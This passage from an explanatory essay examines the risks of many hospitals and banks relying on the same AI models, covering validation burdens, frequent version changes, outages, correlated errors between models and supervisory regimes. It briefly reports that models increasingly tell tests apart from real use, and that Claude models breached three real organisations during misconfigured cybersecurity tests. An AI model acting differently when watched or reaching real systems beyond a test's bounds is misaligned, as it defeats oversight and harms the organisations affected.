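A doctor who spots an error in a patient's note is therefore two contracts away from the people who can correct the model, and they may not know that hospitals use it for notes. Bengio and colleagues point out that models used in so many sectors are very difficult to test thoroughly before release. They cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models that had done well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

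### Seven weeks at the top

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks which language model scores highest on an index built from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times in the two years between full validations of a bank's riskiest models, and five or six times during an audit as long as Stanford's.

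Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished 0.3 points behind the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, although the uncertainty range around each score was more than 10 points wide. Counting only clear differences would moderately lengthen some of the leads.

A hospital doesn't have to switch whenever a new model becomes the best available, because developers usually keep older versions available for a while. How long they do so matters more. Suppose a developer supports each version for 12 months and a hospital needs nine months to validate it. If the hospital finishes validation before using the version, it gets three months of use before the developer withdraws it. If validation took two months, the hospital would get ten. The hospital could start validating the next version early, but the same few people would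 then be testing one version while monitoring another.

### What a new version invalidates

When a model is replaced by a new version, any of the validator's measurements of the old one may no longer hold, including error rates, results for each group of patients and the calibration of any judge model. Reviewers' experience also becomes less useful, because they learned where the old version tends to go wrong. The stated use, test cases and pass marks remain valid, so a repeat validation should cost less than the first, as the Stanford team expected of its audits.

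A more accurate version of a model can still make new mistakes. Suppose the old version misreads 50 of 1,000 test documents and the new one misreads 40. If only 10 documents are misread by both, the new version makes 30 mistakes that staff have not seen before. Validators have to compare the results document by document, because the two totals don't show these new mistakes.

Benchmarks can miss such changes too. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A developer could easily release a change like this as an improvement in tone, and a hospital using the model would have little reason to suspect that the medical advice had changed.

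### Outages, changed models and inherited errors

An outage is the easiest failure to notice. An application stops when anything it needs stops, so risks add up along the supply chain. If the cloud, the model, the vendor's software and the hospital's network each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, each is down for about nine hours a year, but the application is down for about 35. During Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, a developer's service that depended on Cloudflare's proxy could have been unreachable even if the model and all the developer's own computers were working. A developer can also withdraw a model deliberately, for example because of a security problem, and the model may then not come back.

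A changed model is harder to notice than an outage. Shelby calls one form of this problem "silent degradation". The model keeps answering on time and in the expected format, but more of its answers are wrong, so software that only checks for outages won't detect it. A customer can check for this without access to the model's internals by running a fixed set of cases with known answers every day, but a small set will miss rare errors.

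Customers can also inherit an error that was in a shared model from the start. Suppose the model reads 03/04 as 4 March when the writer meant 3 April. A hospital's tool built on it records the wrong date for a treatment, and a bank's tool records the wrong date for a loan payment. The model hasn't stopped or changed, so neither an outage alarm nor a comparison with yesterday's answers would reveal the fault. When the developer corrects it, every customer gets a new version to validate.

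These two errors are a common-mode failure. They could start a cascade if, for example, an insurer's software rejected a claim because of the hospital's wrong date, and the patient then missed a payment to the bank.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second model from another company can catch inherited errors by reading the same documents, but it catches fewer if the two models tend to misread the same ones. Suppose each model misreads 5% of documents. If their errors are independent, both misread the same document 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If one model misreads 40% of the documents the other misreads, both are wrong 2% of the time (0.05 × 0.4), which is eight times as often.

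Software that compares the two answers can still catch a double error if the wrong answers differ. Let e be the first model's error rate, c the chance that the second model also errs when the first does, and a the chance that the two wrong answers match. The share of cases in which an error gets past the comparison is then

e × c × a

The table assumes three possible wrong answers per document. In the independent column, the models choose among them at random, so a is one third. In the correlated column, c is 40% and a is 60%.

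| Per 10,000 documents | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 200 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 8 | 120 |
| Models disagree, so a person has to check | 967 | 680 |

The correlated pair lets through about 14 times as many errors, but it disagrees less often, so staff have less to check. A manager who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would choose the worse pair.

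The 40% is invented, but the 60% is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A hospital that used one to check the other would have had almost no protection against these shared errors.

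Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since unrelated models can choose the same tempting wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model were wrong half the time and their errors were independent, there would almost certainly be no such questions. But some questions are harder than others, and a few may have a wrong official answer.

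Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors probably explain much of the shortfall, because 15 models with independent errors, each right 75% of the time, would produce a correct majority on 98% of questions. Weak models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

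Shared errors also undermine the automated grading that some banks use. In tests by Kim and colleagues, judge models gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate the error rates for each pair of judge and graded model.

### Can one good model be safer than many?

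Sharing a model can make decisions worse even if the model is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two employers that choose in random order, each hiring one person from the same group of candidates.

Suppose two hospitals are choosing among three doctors, who would be worth 10, 2 and 0 to whichever hospital hired them. A ranking either puts the doctors in the right order or reverses it. Each hospital's own staff reverse the order 30% of the time, independently of the other hospital's staff. An algorithm that both hospitals can buy reverses it 20% of the time.

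If both hospitals use the algorithm, they hire the two best doctors 80% of the time. The rest of the time, the first hospital hires the worst doctor, the second hires the middle one, and nobody hires the best. The average total value is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. If both rely on their own staff, the second hospital often hires the best doctor after the first has overlooked them, and the average total is 0.49 × 12 + 0.42 × 10 + 0.09 × 2 = 10.26. But each hospital does better with the algorithm whatever the other one does, so both buy it and end up slightly worse off than if both had relied on their own staff.

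This result holds only if the shared algorithm is not too much better than the staff. If the algorithm were wrong only 10% of the time, the total would rise to 11 and sharing would be the better choice.

Raghavan has since helped make the case for sharing. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that models like this one assume independent errors, although human recruiters share biases too. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, because there is only one ranking to inspect. In principle, a company could combine many models into one shared model that performs at least as well as they do separately, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies.

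Kim and colleagues used real CVs and language models to simulate hiring. Employers did best when they used the latest models from several companies, which were more accurate but also more correlated than randomly selected models. They did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. This supports buying good models, but not necessarily having everyone buy the same one.

Hiring is an unusually favourable case for sharing an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This reasoning doesn't apply to loans or diagnoses. If every bank's model wrongly rejects the same borrower, another borrower doesn't necessarily benefit, and nobody benefits when a model misses a tumour.

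Another of Kim and colleagues' simulations is closer to lending. Each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants, with no fixed total number of places to fill. If the employers had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, but a sound borrower rejected by every bank in this way could not get a loan by trying another.

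For faults that disable a whole hospital, the choice between separate models and a shared one depends on how much worse it is for hospitals to fail together. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a separate model, test it with the few hours they have, and face a 5% chance a year of a serious fault. If they pooled those hours to test one shared model, the chance might fall to 1%. The separate models would cause an average of five hospital failures a year. The shared model would cause 100 simultaneous failures about once a century, an average of one a year. Sharing is therefore worse only if each failure does more than five times as much harm when all 100 hospitals fail together. This could be true of an outage that leaves patients with nowhere else to go, but it is less likely for a fault in a tool that drafts letters.

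### Testing the shared model once

Independent testing of the model before it reaches vendors could find the date error once for all customers and save them a lot of work. If 1,000 customers each spent 115 hours on their own audit, the total would be 115,000 hours. One independent test of 10,000 hours, followed by 40 hours of local testing at each customer, would take 50,000 hours in total.

New versions quickly reduce the saving. If the developer replaced the model every seven weeks and each version needed the full 10,000 hours, the laboratory would need about 36 full-time testers for that one model. Outside testers also often lack information about the training data. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

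Testers need safe facilities as well as time. Testing whether a model can break into computers requires target computers, and a network setup mistake can expose real ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). More ordinary tests also need safeguards. A hospital testing an AI agent that can order drugs needs a copy of its records system that cannot send orders to the real pharmacy. If only one such copy exists, hiring more testers will do little to shorten the queue for testing.

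### Fallback models and people

A fallback model protects against an outage even if it makes the same mistakes as the main one, but it should run on a different cloud, because one fault could otherwise stop both. A fallback meant to catch inherited errors has to make different mistakes, and the most accurate alternative may not. In both cases the customer has to validate the second model too, which could nearly double the work. If the customer switches to an untested model during an outage, its errors may go unnoticed, even though the outage itself was obvious.

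The supplier of the fallback also needs spare capacity. When a large supplier fails, its customers turn to its rivals, so three equal suppliers would each have to keep a third of their capacity free to cover the loss of one, like the three power lines in the earlier example. AI chips are expensive, and a company has little reason to leave a third of them idle for its competitors' customers. Some applications might therefore fail even though their owners had contracted for a fallback.

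A bank can also fall back on people or on simple rules. Shelby recommends sorting AI tools by how important they are and by whether the firm could replace the model, manage without it for a time, or do neither. He warns that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Suppose an assistant answers 8,000 of a bank's 10,000 daily questions, and the bank keeps only enough staff for the other 2,000. If the assistant stops, each employee has five times as many questions as usual. Shelby's scheme helps a bank notice this shortfall before an outage. However, his paper illustrates the scheme with invented cases, so it is not evidence that firms that use it recover faster.

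### What financial supervisors can require

UK financial firms must already decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. A 2023 law also lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure would threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Regulators published rules for this regime in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators were still expecting major AI and cloud companies to be designated.

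Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage technology risks, test how well they cope with disruption, report incidents and oversee their suppliers. It also allows authorities to directly oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. Shelby argues that an AI system supporting a financial service falls under both the UK and EU regimes, so firms cannot put off this work until the EU's postponed AI duties begin.

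Designation is useful because a supervisor can press a supplier for information that a single bank might never get. But both regimes mainly aim to keep services running, and a model can keep running while giving every bank the same wrong answer. Shelby proposes that firms set limits on incorrect answers as well as on outages. For example, a bank might treat its document reader as failed once it misreads more than 2% of a test set. He acknowledges that such limits are hard to monitor when the model belongs to an outside supplier that can change the version without notice.

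Designating a cloud company for oversight could lead to better backup data centres, but would give supervisors little influence over when a separate model developer releases a new version. Both regimes are designed for finance. A hospital that uses the same model would benefit from repairs the supplier makes for banks, but the rules would not require supervisors to ask how a fault affects patients.

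Information about which models share errors would help both sectors, and much of it would take little extra work to collect. Benchmarks already test many models on the same questions, so Kim and colleagues encourage the organisations that run them to track how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Supervisors could add test documents from banks and hospitals. Customers could then look for the fallback model least likely to repeat their main model's mistakes.
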